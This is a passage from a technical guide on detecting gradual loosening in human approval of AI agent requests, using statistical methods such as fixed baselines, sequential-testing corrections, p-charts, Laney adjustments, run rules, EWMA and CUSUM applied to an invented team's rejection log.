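Averaged over these two teams, the run length without any change is about 1,400 weeks. This is far above the intended 100, but it describes neither team. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) similarly notes that estimated limits on factory charts can make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length increases. Because of this problem, *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) recommends designing a chart so that, with high probability, it performs acceptably with the baseline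 the user actually has. An organisation usually draws one baseline and keeps it for some time, so its results depend on that baseline and not on the average over all possible baselines.

That paper uses the bootstrap. The analyst draws many artificial baselines from the real one, sees how much the false-alarm rate varies among them, and moves the alarm line until, for example, 90% of them meet the target. For the invented team, this usually lowers the line, so a real fall takes longer to detect. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) also widens the limits to allow for a small baseline and acknowledges that this has a drawback.

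Recommendations on baseline size differ because they concern different charts. In that 2021 study of a chart for variance, the widened limits were close to the ideal ones with about 50 or more baseline samples. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which concerns short production runs, recommends at least 100 samples if the false-alarm rate must be guaranteed. With 25 samples, a chart designed for an average run length of 30 achieved averages between about 24 and 31. Both studies used samples of five measurements, so neither the 50 nor the 100 translates directly into a number of approval decisions. It is safer to simulate the team's own rule with its own rejection rate, as in the table.

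### Testing every quarter without adding false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run. If the invented team's true rate never changed and it compared every new quarter with the first, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 25% after eight comparisons and about 42% after 20. Eight independent tests would give 34%, but these tests share a baseline, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

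Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where researchers look repeatedly at accumulating results. Lakens's *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues showing that five equally spaced looks raise a 5% error rate to 14.2%, and 100 looks raise it to 37.4%. An article in the James Lind Library reports that McPherson, in 1974, found a rate of nearly 20% after ten looks. A stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brought the overall rate back to 5%. McPherson also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of looks in advance, since nobody can adjust for an unknown number.

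The simplest adjustment for the invented team is to divide the 5% by the number of planned comparisons. With eight comparisons, each test has a significance level of 0.625%, and *z* must pass 2.73 instead of 1.96. The comparison with the first quarter then signals in the fifth quarter instead of the fourth, a short delay in return for fewer false alarms. The comparison with a rolling year never signals. If a team tests four risk classes separately, it makes 32 comparisons, and the threshold rises to about 3.16.

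This adjustment covers only eight comparisons, the last of them in the ninth quarter, and it does not allow for a manager who checks the dashboard every Monday. A confidence sequence allows for both later comparisons and weekly checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, which the analyst must choose without looking at the results. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a confidence sequence remains valid under continuous monitoring and that the analyst may stop at any time for any reason.

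Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. Adapted to approve-or-reject decisions, it puts the interval after *t* decisions at

average rate so far ± 0.85 × √((log log 2*t* + 0.72 log(10.4/α))/*t*)

where α is the permitted error, here 0.05, and the logarithms are natural. After 13,000 decisions this gives ±1.85 points, four times the ordinary ±0.47. It is so wide partly because it has to work for any rejection rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Howard and colleagues themselves recommend the formula only where simplicity is vital. One of their numerical methods stays within twice the width of ordinary intervals over a very wide range of sample sizes. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes approximate versions that, like ordinary intervals, rely on large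 samples, which may be good enough for a log of this size.

A confidence sequence can track the average rate over all decisions so far, so the true rate need not be constant. But that average responds slowly. By the ninth quarter, the invented team's average since the baseline is still 6.9%, although its current rate is 6%. If the sequence were twice as wide as an ordinary interval, its upper end would not fall below the baseline's interval (about 7.5% to 8.5%) until the seventh quarter, two quarters after the adjusted threshold signalled. A confidence sequence is worth this delay when people look at the data often and at unplanned times, but a team that checks only once a quarter can use the simpler threshold.

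### When the standard was supposed to change

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that the original standard may have been wrong from the start or may now be out of date. Reviewers may have been too strict because agents were new to them, or too lax because nobody had seen an accident yet. The policy may also have been written for a weaker agent. If an early version often deleted the wrong folder, refusing most deletions made sense then but may be wasteful now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability and advises developers to base such decisions on performance data.

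If the first standard was too strict, that is a good reason to change it, but not to discard the old baseline. A baseline is a point of reference and need not be a target. A fall in the rejection rate may be welcome, and comparing the current rate with the baseline shows how large the fall was. The organisation still needs to know whether it intended all of it.

An organisation can distinguish deliberate policy changes from unauthorised loosening by numbering its baselines. Each deliberate change creates a new version, whose entry should record the date, the new wording, the reason, the supporting evidence and a forecast of how far the rejection rate will move. The best way to make this forecast is to apply the new rule to requests from the first baseline. Starting afresh from the latest quarter would be easier, but the new baseline would include any unauthorised loosening up to that point.

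Suppose the invented team decides, at the start of the fifth quarter, that agents may install packages from an approved list. In the first quarter, reviewers refused 52 such requests, or 0.4% of the total. The second version of the baseline is therefore 7.6%, assuming that agents still submit such requests about as often. By the ninth quarter, the rejection rate is 2 points below the first version. The new rule explains 0.4 points of that fall, and nothing in the record explains the other 1.6. If the team had instead used the fifth quarter's rate of 7% as the new baseline, the unexplained fall would appear to be only 1 point.

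NHS Education for Scotland suggests recalculating a chart once there is enough evidence that a process has fundamentally changed. That works for a hospital team that is trying to change its process and wants to see whether the improvement lasts. In a log of approvals, lasting loosening would meet the same condition, so a new version should require both a sustained shift in the data and a recorded decision that explains it.

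Climate science has used two baselines for years. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines the standard "normal" as the average of the most recent 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0. According to WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate*, planners in areas such as energy and farming need current figures, but WMO still recommends 1961–1990 as the reference for long-term change.

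American defence spending shows how cost growth can go unreported when it is measured only against the latest baseline. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Department of Defense must notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises too far above its baseline. According to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, the department could once avoid a breach by giving a programme a new baseline. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, Congress added a comparison with the original estimate, which put 11 programmes that had not been in breach into the "significant" category. A significant breach now means growth of at least 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original one.

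When the law changed, Congress let even the original baseline be replaced with the current estimate for programmes already more than 50% above it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone avoided being counted as breaches because of this revision. However, a note in the U.S. Code requires later reports on such programmes to show both the unrevised first estimate and its replacement. The case is evidence that a fixed baseline exposes growth that a movable one can hide, but not that exposing the growth stops it. Cost growth later seemed to decline, but the Congressional Research Service found that few analysts attributed this to the act.

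The pair of thresholds is worth copying because deliberate changes can also add up. Four new rules that each lower the expected rejection rate by 0.4 points may all have good reasons, and each may look minor compared with the previous version. Together they lower the rate by 1.6 points, which perhaps nobody would have approved in one step. A wider limit on the total change from the first version leaves room for justified changes but forces someone to consider their combined effect.

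## Control charts for rejection rates

A control chart lets a team compare the rejection rate with the baseline every week instead of once a quarter. It plots the rate over time, with a centre line at the baseline and limits on either side that the rate seldom crosses by chance alone. Walter Shewhart introduced the idea at Bell Labs in 1924 to make telephone equipment more reliable, and hospitals now use such charts to track infections, deaths and waiting times.

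### Building a p-chart

The version for proportions is the p-chart. Its centre line, *p̄*, is the number of refusals in the baseline divided by the number of decisions, which is 8% for the invented team. The limits lie three standard errors ("three sigma") away. For a week with *n* decisions:

limits = *p̄* ± 3 × √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

With a weekly standard error of 0.86 percentage points, the limits are 5.43% and 10.57%, so the chart signals in any week with 54 or fewer refusals, or 106 or more. If the number of requests varies, each week gets its own limits. In a holiday week with 400 requests, the lower limit drops to 3.93%.

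Shewhart wanted to separate two kinds of variation. "Common causes" are the many small influences always present, such as which requests arrive on a given day. A "special cause" is something new, such as a changed instruction to reviewers. If refusals drop from 84 one week to 75 the next, an investigator will probably find no special cause, because common causes produce differences of that size all the time. A drop to 50 is worth investigating.

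Shewhart justified limits of three standard errors by saying that they worked in practice. With normally distributed data, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. The invented team would get a false alarm about once in 330 weeks, but one at the lower limit only about once in 1,100 weeks, or 21 years. False alarms are rarer at the lower limit because refusal counts are slightly skewed, with unusually high counts a little more common than unusually low ones.

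### What a weekly chart misses

The same limit that makes false alarms rare also makes the chart slow to detect a real decline. If the true rejection rate drops by a quarter, from 8% to 6%, the weekly figure falls below 5.43% only about 22% of the time by the normal approximation, or 23% by an exact calculation. The average wait for an alarm is therefore more than four weeks, and about one time in eight there is still no alarm after eight weeks.

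A gradual fall takes far longer to detect. When the invented team's rejection rate falls by 0.25 percentage points each quarter, the chart has only about a 43% chance of signalling by the end of the fifth quarter, when the rate is down to 7%. That chance rises to 70% by the end of the sixth quarter and 91% by the end of the seventh. The first alarm would therefore typically come more than a year after the loosening began.

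Larger groups make a sustained drop easier to detect. If each point covers four weeks, the standard error halves to 0.43 points and the lower limit rises to 6.71%. At a true rate of 6%, each point would have about a 97% chance of falling below that limit, compared with a 66% chance of at least one alarm from four weekly points. But the team would get a result only every four weeks, and the average may hide a drop that lasts one week.

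The usual formula also ignores chance error in the baseline. This hardly matters for weekly points, but it matters for quarterly points because a one-quarter baseline has as much chance error as they do. Allowing for both errors moves the lower limit of a quarterly chart from 7.29% to 6.99%.

### When refusals are rare

Reviewers who approve nearly everything can make a p-chart useless for detecting loosening. A rejection rate cannot fall below zero, so if the lower limit is zero or negative, no week can ever cross it. The limit is positive only if *p̄* is greater than 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

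*n* > 9(1 − *p̄*)/*p̄*

At a rejection rate of 8%, each point on the chart needs at least 104 decisions before it can signal a fall. At 3%, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's permission prompts, it needs more than 291, and at 1% more than 891. If the invented team's ten reviewers each make 100 decisions a week, a weekly chart for one reviewer could never signal a fall, even if that person approved every request.

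Barely meeting the requirement is not enough either. With 300 decisions a week and a baseline refusal rate of 3%, the lower limit is just above zero, so only a week with no refusals falls below it and triggers an alarm. If reviewers began refusing half as many requests, about one week in 93 would have no refusals.

An alternative is to chart the number of decisions between consecutive rejections. Loosening makes these gaps longer. If reviewers reject a share *p* of requests independently, the chance of at least *k* approvals in a row after a rejection is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 3%, the chance of at least 217 approvals in a row is about 0.00135, the same as the chance that a normally distributed value falls below a lower three-sigma limit.

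If a team made 300 decisions a week, rejected 3% of them, and raised an alarm after 217 straight approvals, it would get a false alarm about every 82 weeks. If its rejection rate halved to 1.5%, the alarm would take six weeks on average. Raising the threshold to 300 approvals would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 years, but the halving would then take 20 weeks to detect. That is still much faster than the weekly p-chart, which would take 93 weeks, because a run of approvals can begin on any day.

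However, a single rejection resets the count, so one strict colleague can keep the gaps short while everyone else loosens. Charting the number of decisions it takes to reach ten rejections makes this less likely, but each point takes longer to collect. An agent that submits 250 nearly identical harmless requests can trigger an alarm by itself, so the team should count such a batch as one decision.

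### Extra variation from rotating reviewers

The p-chart's formula assumes that every request has the same chance of rejection, week after week. A rotating team breaks this assumption. For example, strict reviewers might reject 10% of requests and lenient ones 5%. If the strict reviewers make 80% of the decisions one week and 40% the next, with lenient reviewers making the rest, the expected rejection rate falls from 9% to 7%.

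Statisticians call variation beyond what the formula predicts "overdispersion". If changes in the reviewer mix add a weekly standard deviation of 1 point to the invented log, the combined standard deviation is √(0.86² + 1²), or 1.32 points. The squares add because the two sources of variation are independent. Limits that allow for both sources are 8% ± 3.95 points, so the lower limit falls from 5.43% to about 4.05%.

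| Invented log, weekly points | Lower limit | Average wait for a false low alarm | Average wait for an alarm at a true rate of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation only | 5.43% | about 20 years | 4 weeks |
| Reviewer mix also varies, ordinary limits | 5.43% | 9 months | 3 weeks |
| Reviewer mix also varies, wider limits | 4.05% | about 15 years | 17 weeks |

With ordinary limits, the team investigates rota changes as if they were changes in standards. Wider limits prevent most of these false alarms, but the team then takes about four months to notice that refusals have fallen by a quarter.

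Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, offers a way to set the wider limits without knowing where the extra variation comes from. His adjusted chart, the p′-chart, measures how much the rate actually varies from one period to the next. The analyst first expresses each week's distance from the centre line in standard errors:

*z*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)/√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*ᵢ)

She then takes the absolute difference between each *z* and the one before it, averages these differences, and divides by 1.128. That constant is the average difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The result, σ*z*, is about 1 if chance explains all the variation and larger if something else contributes. The new limits are:

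*p̄* ± 3 × √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*ᵢ) × σ*z*

In the invented log, σ*z* should be about 1.54, which gives the lower limit of 4.05%.

The problem is clearest in very large samples, where chance variation almost vanishes but other variation remains. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* applies the method to the share of patients seen within four hours at NHS emergency departments, using 20 weeks of data with roughly 280,000 attendances each. The ordinary limits are 0.12 percentage points from the average of 95.3%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. For these data σ*z* is nearly 11, which widens the limits to about 1.3 points from the average, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

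Calculating the limits from differences between neighbouring weeks helps detect slow loosening, because a gradual decline hardly affects those differences. The invented team's rate falls by only 0.02 points a week. An ordinary standard deviation over all nine quarters would treat the decline as normal variation and widen the limits by about 25%.

But the method can underestimate variation that lasts for several weeks. If the rota changes monthly, most neighbouring weeks have the same reviewers, so the differences between them leave out much of the effect of changing staff. The estimate is also rough when the baseline is short. With 13 weeks, the estimate of σ*z* is typically off by about a quarter, so a true value of 1 could easily come out as 0.75 or 1.25, which would put the lower limit at 6.1% or 4.8%.

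According to *Prime Charts*, Laney recommends the adjusted chart as a general default because it nearly matches the ordinary one when there is no extra variation. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance*, which discusses charts that compare disease rates across areas, advises analysts to look first for a missing variable that explains the variation and to treat statistical correction as a last resort. This advice suits a decision log that records who made each decision. The team can calculate the expected rejection rate from each week's rota and chart the departure from it. The team should also keep the unadjusted chart, since a more lenient mix of reviewers still weakens protection.

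The correction can greatly change which institutions are flagged. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* found several outliers among 41 hospitals using ordinary limits. After correction, only two stood out, one worse than expected and one better. We can't tell from the chart alone whether the wider limits prevented ordinary hospitals from being wrongly flagged or hid some that really were worse.

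The choice of control limits matters more when the change is small. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project to change which intravenous fluids doctors prescribed to children, tested for overdispersion and then used Laney's chart. At one hospital, the share of orders for the recommended fluid rose from 44% to about 96%, which would be obvious with almost any limits. Whether a chart detects a two-point loosening can depend on which limits it uses.

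### Run rules and their false alarms

A standard p-chart judges each week separately, so ten weeks slightly below the centre line produce no alarm. Run rules look for such patterns. The best-known set comes from a 1956 handbook by the manufacturer Western Electric. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, list its four conditions for an alarm, shown here with the corresponding lower lines for the invented log:

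- one point beyond a three-sigma limit (below 5.43%)
- two out of three successive points beyond a two-sigma limit (below 6.28%)
- four out of five successive points beyond a one-sigma limit (below 7.14%)
- eight or more successive points on the same side of the centre line (below 8%)

A rule that signals after eight successive weeks below 8% is particularly useful for detecting small, lasting falls in the rejection rate. At a true rate of 7%, it signals after about 15 weeks on average, compared with 41 for the lower three-sigma limit. At 6%, it takes about eight weeks, the minimum the rule allows, which is twice as long as the three-sigma limit takes.

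Each added rule makes false alarms more likely. According to the encyclopaedia article *Western Electric rules*, using all four rules raises the false-alarm rate from one in 370 points to one in 91.75. On a weekly chart, that means a false alarm every 21 months instead of every seven years. If the team charts four independent risk classes this way, it should expect a false alarm on one of the charts about every 23 weeks.

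Frequent plotting also produces more false alarms. Bzik, writing for the standards body ASTM, gives the example of an automatic measurement taken every four minutes. Three-sigma limits then produce nearly one false alarm a day, even if nothing changes. A dashboard that adds a point every few minutes would have the same problem, however rarely anyone looked at it.

The popular trend rule, which signals after an unusually long series of points that each rise or each fall, adds false alarms and does little to detect drift. In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) simulated charts whose average moved by up to 0.3 standard deviations with every point. Even with the fastest drift and 100 points, only about 20% of charts triggered the rule. Random ups and downs are larger than the drift between neighbouring points, so they keep interrupting the series.

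Anhøj and Olesen had much better results with two other rules, which detect an unusually long run on one side of the median or unusually few crossings of it. With 20 points, the team would need a run longer than seven points, or fewer than six crossings, to trigger a rule. At a drift of 0.3 standard deviations per point, nearly all the simulated charts triggered these rules within 20 points. The invented team's decline is only about 0.02 standard deviations a week, less than a quarter of the slowest drift they simulated, so it would take far longer to detect.

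Each of these two rules has a false-alarm rate of about 5% for a chart of fixed length. A team that rechecks the chart every week will have a higher overall rate. Anhøj and Olesen acknowledge this difference and say the rules have worked well in their practice, which is weaker evidence than a simulation of repeated checks would be.

In the later study, Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen simulated 60,000 series, with and without a sudden shift of two standard deviations. As they added rules or lengthened the series, an alarm became weaker evidence of a real shift, and the lack of an alarm became stronger evidence that there was none. They advise choosing the rules deliberately, preferably before collecting data. Otherwise, an analyst who suspects loosening can keep trying rules until one raises an alarm.

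### Exponentially weighted moving averages

A more systematic way to use earlier weeks is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, give the formula:

*Z*ₜ = λ*Y*ₜ + (1 − λ)*Z*ₜ₋₁

Here *Y*ₜ is this week's rejection rate, *Z*ₜ₋₁ is last week's average, and λ is the weight on the new week, between 0 and 1. The average starts at the baseline rate. With λ = 0.1, this week counts for 10%, last week for 9%, the week before for 8.1%, and so on. With λ = 1, the chart becomes an ordinary one that plots each week's rate separately.

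An average varies less than the weekly rates, so its limits can be much narrower. Once the chart has run for a while, they are:

baseline ± *L* × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ))

where σ is the weekly standard deviation and *L* sets the false-alarm rate. For λ = 0.1, Lucas and Saccucci give *L* = 2.814 for an average of 500 points between false alarms. With the invented team's σ of 0.86 points, the lower limit is 7.45%.

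Suppose the rejection rate is then exactly 6% for several weeks. The average falls from 8% to 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8%, then to 7.62%, 7.46% and 7.31%. It crosses its limit in the fourth week, although no weekly rate is below the p-chart's limit of 5.43%.

Lucas and Saccucci calculated how long both kinds of chart take to detect lasting shifts of different sizes. The table converts their shifts into rejection rates for the invented log. Their figures assume normally distributed data, so they are approximate for rejections.

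| Lasting shift | Equivalent rejection rate (invented log) | Average points to signal, ordinary chart | Average points to signal, EWMA with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 500 | 500 |
| 0.25σ | 7.8% | 374 | 106 |
| 0.5σ | 7.6% | 201 | 31 |
| 1σ | 7.1% | 55 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3% | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 3σ | 5.4% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

At the same false-alarm rate, an EWMA chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation more than six times as fast as an ordinary chart. The ordinary chart is slightly faster only for very large shifts. By a rough calculation from these figures, an EWMA chart would usually signal the invented team's gradual decline in the third or fourth quarter, while the weekly p-chart would typically take until the sixth.

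A smaller λ gives old data more weight and makes the chart more sensitive to small shifts. With λ = 0.03, the wait to detect a shift of 0.25σ falls from 106 points to 77, but the wait to detect a shift of 3σ rises from 2.9 to 4.0. Lucas and Saccucci also describe combining an EWMA with ordinary limits on each point to catch both small and large shifts. The combination needs slightly wider limits to keep the same false-alarm rate.

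Reviewer rotation affects this chart too. Using the combined standard deviation of 1.32 points moves the lower limit from 7.45% to 7.15%. Even that limit is too high if the same people stay on duty for weeks at a time, because the formula assumes independent weeks. Two months without the strictest reviewer could pull the average below the limit, or produce eight low weeks in a row, even if no one's standards changed.

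## CUSUM tests for small, lasting shifts

A p-chart uses each week's data separately, and an EWMA gives older weeks progressively less weight. A CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total of the evidence that the rejection rate has shifted and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold. E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954. The team can update the total after every decision instead of grouping decisions by week, so weak evidence can build up over thousands of decisions.

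### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the invented team wants to detect a fall from its baseline rejection rate of 8% to 6%. A refusal is only 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 times as likely at the lower rate, so each refusal is evidence against a fall. An approval is 0.94/0.92 = 1.022 times as likely, which is very weak evidence for one. If decisions are independent, the ratios for a series of decisions multiply. Their logarithms add, which is easier to work with, so each decision gets a weight *W*:

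- refusal: *W* = ln(0.06/0.08) = −0.288
- approval: *W* = ln(0.94/0.92) = +0.0215

In hospital monitoring, a bad outcome usually raises the total and a success lowers it. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) use the same kind of weights this way for German hospitals in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*. In a log of approvals, approvals raise the total because too few refusals are the warning sign.

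If the team knew when a shift might have begun, it could simply add the weights from that point on. Since it doesn't know, it considers every possible starting point and uses the one that gives the largest sum. As Granjon (2014), in *The CUSUM algorithm*, explains, a simple rule produces this largest sum without any searching:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *W*)

The team raises an alarm when *S* passes a chosen height *h*. The table shows ten decisions from the invented log, starting when *S* is 0.300. Three of the ten are refusals, which is far more than usual but shows how the rule works.

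| Decision | Outcome | Previous *S* + *W* | New *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 2 | Approved | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 3 | Refused | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 4 | Approved | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 5 | Approved | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 6 | Refused | −0.189 | 0 |
| 7 | Approved | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | Refused | −0.266 | 0 |
| 9 | Approved | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 10 | Approved | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The reset at zero stops a strict period from hiding a later lenient one. Without it, the total would fall by about 168 during a year at 8%. If the rate then dropped to 6%, the total would take another 57 weeks to return to its starting value. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives this as the reason for never letting the sum go negative. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation*, criticise a simpler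 chart that surgeons use because it adds up the differences between actual and expected complications with no reset, so a good run can mask a bad one.

When an alarm sounds, the point just after *S* last stood at zero is an estimate of when the change began. Cordier and colleagues mark the stretch from that point to the alarm on the surgeon's chart and count the extra complications in it. The invented team could count missing refusals in the same way. If *S* left zero 1,600 decisions ago and has just reached 5.8, the weights imply that reviewers refused about 93 of those requests, compared with 128 expected at 8%. The 35 missing refusals probably overstate the loosening, because the rule picks out a stretch where refusals were unusually rare.

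### How high to set the alarm

A low *h* gives quick detection and many false alarms. To choose a value, the team needs the average run length with and without a shift. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* notes that exact formulas are generally unavailable, so statisticians use approximations. Those below build on Abraham Wald's theory of sequential tests:

average decisions between false alarms ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1)/|μ₀|

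average decisions to detect the shift ≈ (*h* + e^(−*h*) − 1)/μ₁

Here μ₀ is the average weight per decision at the baseline rate, and μ₁ is the average weight at the lower rate. For the invented team, μ₀ = 0.08 × (−0.288) + 0.92 × 0.0215, which is about −0.00323 when calculated with unrounded weights. At a rate of 6%, μ₁ is about 0.00295. The last column of the table assumes 52,000 decisions a year.

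| *h* | Average decisions between false alarms | Average decisions to detect an abrupt fall to 6% | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 9,900 | 890 | over 99% |
| 5.8 | 100,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| 8.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 5% |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 800 more decisions, or less than a week, because the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold *h*, while the detection delay grows linearly.

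The formulas ignore overshoot by treating the sum as landing exactly on *h* or zero, when it jumps past them. Jumps past *h* are tiny here because an approval adds only 0.0215, but a refusal can carry the sum well below zero. A more exact calculation for *h* = 5.8 gives about 110,000 decisions between false alarms and 1,660 to detection, so the formulas are accurate enough for planning. They would be less accurate for weights that are large compared with *h*.

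The formulas also assume that *S* is zero when the shift begins. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, point out that a shift usually comes after monitoring has started, when the total may already be above zero. For the invented team, this shortens the average wait by roughly a tenth.

Even if the first false alarm comes after 100,000 decisions on average, or about two years, it can come much sooner. Hubig and colleagues note that run lengths are skewed, with many short runs and a few very long ones, which makes it hard for clinicians to choose a suitable average. They propose fixing the chance of a false alarm over a set period instead. The analyst simulates many sequences of decisions at the baseline rate, each as long as the period, and records the highest value of *S* in each. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, she sets *h*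 at the value that only 5% of the sequences exceed. This method also works when no formula fits, for example when the baseline rate differs between risk classes.

When Hubig and colleagues tried this on simulated hospital data, most of their tests had little chance of detecting a real deterioration within a year. The large hospitals had only 105 relevant patients a year, and the small ones had seven. In one small-hospital case, a single bad outcome was enough to trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm probability was about 15% however low they set their target. A team that reviews 1,000 requests a week has far more data, but a CUSUM for a rare kind of request could have the same problem.

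Errors in the baseline affect a CUSUM as much as any other chart. Suppose the invented team recorded 8% in its first quarter, but the true rate was 7.75%, about one standard error lower. If nothing changed afterwards, *h* = 5.8 would give a false alarm every 43,000 decisions instead of every 100,000. If the true rate was 8.25%, the interval would be about 250,000 decisions.

*Sequential monitoring of a Bernoulli sequence when the pre-change parameter is unknown* (2013) describes a method that doesn't need a known baseline. In simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM that knew the rates before and after the change. Granjon suggests estimating an unknown baseline from all the data so far, but that estimate would come to include data from any slow loosening, which would partly hide it.

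### A fair comparison with the weekly chart

With *h* = 5.8, the CUSUM detects a fall to 6% in about 11 days on average, while the weekly p-chart takes more than four weeks. But this comparison is uneven because the CUSUM gives more false alarms, about one every 100 weeks compared with about one every 1,100 weeks at the p-chart's lower limit. The next table compares rules with similar false-alarm rates.

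| Rule (invented log) | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to signal at 7% | Average weeks to signal at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any week with 60 refusals or fewer | about 100 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 5.8 | about 100 | 6 | 1.6 |
| p-chart, lower three-sigma limit | about 1,100 | 41 | 4.4 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 8.2 | about 1,100 | 12 | 2.4 |

If the team tolerates a false alarm every two years, the CUSUM is only slightly faster at detecting a fall to 6%. Its advantage grows when the shift is smaller or false alarms must be rarer. For a sudden drop to 4%, either of the stricter rules would signal in about a week.

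According to Granjon, Lorden showed in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM, and Moustakides and Ritov later extended the result to ordinary false-alarm rates. These results assume that decisions are independent and that the rate changes abruptly from one known value to another, and slow loosening in a real team meets none of these conditions exactly.

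### When the rate falls gradually

One refusal lowers the total as much as about 13.4 approvals raise it, so the total tends upward only if reviewers refuse less than about 6.96% of requests. In the invented log, the refusal rate first falls below that level in the sixth quarter, when it reaches 6.75%. Until then, decisions still lower the total on average, even though reviewers have been refusing fewer requests for a year.

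An alarm can still come earlier, because a chance run of approvals pushes *S* over the limit more often as the rate falls. With *h* = 8.2, the invented team has about an even chance of an alarm by the end of the fourth quarter, according to a rough calculation. The p-chart, with a similar false-alarm rate, has only a 43% chance by the end of the fifth.

Tuning the test to a smaller shift makes it more likely to raise an alarm. If the team compares a refusal rate of 8% with one of 7%, the weights become −0.134 for a refusal and +0.0108 for an approval, and the total tends to rise when the actual rate is below 7.49%. The chance of an alarm by the end of the fourth quarter then increases to more than 75%, at the same false-alarm rate. The table shows the trade-offs between different targets. Each test averages about 100 weeks between false alarms, and the waits for an alarm assume an abrupt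 fall in the refusal rate.

| Tuned to a fall from 8% to | *h* | Total tends upward below | Average weeks to signal at 7.5% | Average weeks to signal at 7% | Average weeks to signal at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.8 | 6.96% | 20 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 7% | 4.4 | 7.49% | 14 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 7.5% | 3.1 | 7.75% | 12 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

Each test is fastest at detecting the shift it was built for, but the differences are modest. Granjon advises tuning to the most likely shift, or to the smallest if several are possible. For slow loosening, this advice favors tuning to a small shift, since every large fall begins as a small one. But a test for very small shifts is more sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the true rate was 7.75% all along, the test tuned to 7.5% would give a false alarm about every 27 weeks. For the invented team, 7% looks like a sensible compromise.

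Hubig and colleagues instead define the target as the smallest failure rate that would be unacceptable, so it depends on the harm rather than on the chart. An organisation could likewise decide how far its rejection rate may fall before somebody has to explain why. This limit is easier to set for one risk class than for the whole log, because a two-percentage-point fall means something different for file deletions than for web searches.

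The generalised likelihood ratio test doesn't require a target rate, because it compares the baseline with whichever later rate fits the data best. Granjon considers it unsuitable for live monitoring because the computation grows with the length of the data. This matters for a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second, but an ordinary computer could easily repeat the calculation every night for a log with 1,000 decisions a week.

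### Running several tests at once

A simpler solution is to run several CUSUMs with different targets, though together they give false alarms more often than any one of them alone. Each of the three tests in the table gives the invented team a false alarm about every 100 weeks. If the tests were independent, running all three would give one about every 33 weeks. Because they use the same decisions, their false alarms often coincide, so the interval is between 33 and 100 weeks.

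The cautious solution is to set each test for 300 weeks. This raises *h* from 5.8 to 6.9 for the test tuned to 6% and increases its average wait at that rate from 1.6 weeks to 2. For the test tuned to 7%, the average wait at 7% rises from 4.8 weeks to 6.3. Simulating the tests together would show how much of this extra delay is unnecessary.

The same arithmetic applies to separate tests for each reviewer. Suppose each of the ten reviewers makes 100 decisions a week and has a baseline of 8%. With *h* = 5.8, each reviewer's test would give a false alarm about every 1,000 weeks, so the team would see one about every 100 weeks. If one reviewer's rate fell from 8% to 6%, the test would take about 16 weeks to detect it, which is slow, but a weekly p-chart for one reviewer could never signal a fall.

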